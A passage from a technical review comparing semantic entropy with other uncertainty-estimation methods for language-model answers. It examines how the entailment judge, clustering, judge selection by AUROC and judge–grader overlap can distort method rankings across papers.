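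In Zhao and colleagues' main experiment on short answers, semantic entropy uses GPT-5-mini to form clusters, while their own score and two other graph-based methods use probabilities from DeBERTaV3. Their score's average AUROC is 0.05 to 0.10 higher than semantic entropy's for all four answering models. Some of that lead may come from the difference in judges. The medical results show that a judge's effect is hard to predict, so semantic entropy does not necessarily benefit from GPT-5-mini being the more capable model. Running semantic entropy with DeBERTaV3 would settle the question. In their experiment on long answers, where all the methods that need entailment use GPT-5-mini, their score leads discrete semantic entropy by 0.01 to 0.06.

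### Rankings from different papers

Rankings from separate papers differ far more than those within the medical experiment. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy, with GPT-3.5 as judge, was clearly better than three rivals. Its average AUROC was 0.790, while theirs ranged from 0.687 to 0.698. McCabe and colleagues used a DeBERTaV3 classifier and placed semantic entropy between 7th and 11th of eleven methods. It is tempting to blame the classifier, but almost everything else about the two experiments differs too:

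| | Farquhar and colleagues | McCabe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's input | Question and answers | Answers only |
| Answering models | LLaMA 2, Falcon, Mistral | Gemma 2 and 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-3.5 |
| Datasets | Five, without supporting passages | Three, including HotpotQA with supporting text |
| Sampling | Only from the likelier tokens | From all tokens |
| Grader of correctness | GPT-4, answering yes or no | GPT-4o-mini, rating from 0 to 100 |
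| Rival methods | Three, none with an entailment judge | Ten, eight of which use the classifier |
| Basis of the ranking | Average AUROC | Simulated contests between pairs of methods |

Both papers sample ten answers at a temperature of 1. But sampling from all tokens produces stranger answers, and Kuhn and colleagues found that their judge became much less accurate when answers were more random. Semantic entropy also ranks lower partly because the later paper compares it with more methods. Six of these ten methods are variants that use the same clusters as semantic entropy, and three are newer.

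McCabe and colleagues' results are more informative when the methods are arranged by how they use the classifier. The ranks are given as 95% confidence intervals.

| What the method uses | Method | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment probabilities | Graph-based estimate of the number of meanings | 1–3 |
| Verdicts on all pairs | Kernel language entropy | 1–3 |
| Clusters and entailment probabilities | Number of meanings, adjusted for unseen ones | 1–4 |
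| Clusters and entailment probabilities | Discrete semantic entropy, adjusted in the same way | 4–5 |
| No classifier | Entropy without grouping | 3–4 |
| No classifier | A score based on word overlap | 6 |
| Clusters, with or without token probabilities | Semantic entropy and four others | 7–11 |

The same classifier supplies both the best and the worst methods, so its output must contain useful information about uncertainty, much of which is lost in clustering. A yes-or-no decision may separate two pairs with entailment probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, while the graph-based estimate treats them almost alike. Kernel language entropy uses verdicts rather than probabilities, but it gives a neutral verdict half the weight of an entailment and considers every pair instead of one representative per cluster. Semantic entropy may therefore rank low more because of greedy clustering than because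 of a poor judge. McCabe and colleagues did not test this, because they kept the clustering method fixed.

Entropy without grouping is the only rival that appears in both papers, and its position relative to semantic entropy did reverse. Two other papers also include it, which helps to test whether the judge was responsible:

| Source | Judge for semantic entropy | Entropy without grouping | Semantic entropy |
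|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Raveendran and colleagues, two models | DeBERTa | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| McCabe and colleagues | DeBERTaV3 | Rank 3–4 | Rank 7–11 |

The figures in the first three rows are average AUROCs. In the third row, which used a DeBERTa classifier, semantic entropy was better than ungrouped entropy in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset, with one tie. This suggests that DeBERTa classifiers don't generally make semantic entropy worse than ungrouped entropy. Something else probably caused the reversal, such as the newer answering models, the sampling or the omission of the question.

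A prompted judge does not guarantee a high rank either. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which used GPT-5-mini as judge, semantic entropy ranked between joint fourth and joint last of eight methods, depending on the answering model. P(True), which asks a model how likely its own answer is to be true, did better than semantic entropy for three of the four models. Farquhar and colleagues had found the opposite, with semantic entropy averaging 0.790 and P(True) 0.698. Both papers used an OpenAI model as judge, so the kind of judge is unlikely to explain the difference.

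Rankings can change within a single paper when only the questions change. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 methods on five models, using one software library and 539 questions in three versions. One version has a single correct answer, another accepts any of several answers, and the third is too vague to answer. Semantic entropy ranked sixth on the single-answer version, first on the several-answer version, and second on all three combined. Semantic density, which also uses the similarity of sampled answers, fell from first on the single-answer version to eleventh on the several-answer version. The paper ranks methods by the prediction rejection ratio, a measure related to AUROC that compares rejecting the most uncertain answers with rejecting answers at random and with perfect rejection.

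A method's drop in rank from one paper to another is therefore weak evidence about the judge. Comparisons like the one by Gautam and colleagues are more reliable, but they are scarce, and so far they have mostly shown reversals of a hundredth or two. Stronger evidence would come from running several methods on the same answers with at least two entailment judges, and reporting confidence intervals for the differences between methods.

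### Choosing the judge by AUROC

If researchers try several judges and report only the highest AUROC, that figure will be too high on average. Suppose four judges are equally good, and each measured AUROC has a standard error of 0.02, with independent errors. The highest of the four measurements will exceed the true AUROC by about 0.02 on average. The bias is smaller when the judges are tested on the same questions, because they share some of the error, and larger when more options are tried. Raveendran and colleagues searched 450 combinations of two clustering settings (9 values of one and 50 of the other) for each model and dataset. Their average gain of 0.004 for the two models in the table is small compared with what such a search could produce by chance, although they used cross-validation to limit this.

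Choosing a judge or threshold on one set of questions and reporting results on another removes the bias. Farquhar and colleagues chose DeBERTa by its AUROC on training data, and Gautam and colleagues tuned their similarity threshold on a separate part of the data. The comparison is still uneven if researchers tune only one of the methods. In the medical experiment, the untuned method won most of the time despite this disadvantage, which strengthens the result. In the experiment by Raveendran and colleagues, the tuned method won by small margins, so tuning may explain its lead.

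Even on separate data, the judge with the highest AUROC may not be the one that best recognizes meaning. For example, a judge that wrongly separates ten differently worded refusals raises the entropy from 0 to 2.30, which increases AUROC if the grader marks refusals as wrong. Selecting by AUROC would then favour this judge over one that correctly groups the refusals. This is reasonable for a system that only has to detect wrong answers, but the high AUROC is not evidence that the judge's clusters represent meanings, or that it will do well on questions where the model doesn't refuse.

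### Similar models as judge and grader

To calculate AUROC, researchers need to know which of the model's answers are right. They usually have a language model compare each answer with a reference answer, which is almost the same task as the entailment judge's. Farquhar and colleagues use GPT-3.5 to check whether one sampled answer entails another, and GPT-4 to check whether the model's answer means the same as the reference answer. Zhao and colleagues use GPT-5-mini for both tasks in their experiment on short answers.

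If the two models share a standard of sameness, semantic entropy can look better than it is. In the BSkyB example, the reference answer is "1998", and the sampled answers include "1998" and "1 October 1998". Suppose the model's main answer is the full date. The outcome depends on whether the judge and the grader treat the year and the full date as the same:

| Judge | Grader | Entropy | Grade | Effect on AUROC |
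|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Low | Right | Helps |
| Different | Different | High | Wrong | Helps |
| Different | Same | High | Right | Hurts |
| Same | Different | Low | Wrong | Hurts |

Agreement between the two models raises AUROC, even if both are too strict. Models from the same family may agree more often because they probably have similar training and tendencies. Replacing the judge with one from another family could then lower AUROC without making the clusters less accurate. Methods with no entailment judge, such as entropy without grouping, would not get the same advantage, so using models from the same family could also affect how methods rank.

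The grader's error rate roughly indicates how large this effect could be. Zhao and colleagues had two people check the grading of 500 answers. The people agreed with each other 95% of the time and with GPT-5-mini 94% of the time on average. Suppose 5% of the answers marked right are really wrong, and 5% of those marked wrong are really right. If these errors are random, a true AUROC of 0.80 will appear as 0.77. If the entailment judge makes the same mistakes as the grader, the measured AUROC will fall by less or even rise. Using the same model for both could therefore raise the measured AUROC by a few hundredths, about as much as the median change of 0.037 from switching between entailment and embeddings in the medical experiment.

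The other experiments have less overlap between judge and grader. McCabe and colleagues use DeBERTaV3 as the judge and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Gautam and colleagues use DeBERTa as the judge and a Qwen3 model as the grader, but one of their three answering models is also a Qwen model, and a grader may be more lenient toward answers from a related model. Differences between graders also complicate comparisons between papers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* points out that papers define correctness in different ways, from exact match to equivalence in meaning, yet researchers compare their results as if they measured the same thing.

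A simple experiment could measure the effect of overlap between judge and grader by scoring the same answers with two judges from different model families and grading them with two graders from the same two families. If overlap matters, each judge will have a higher AUROC with the grader from its own family.
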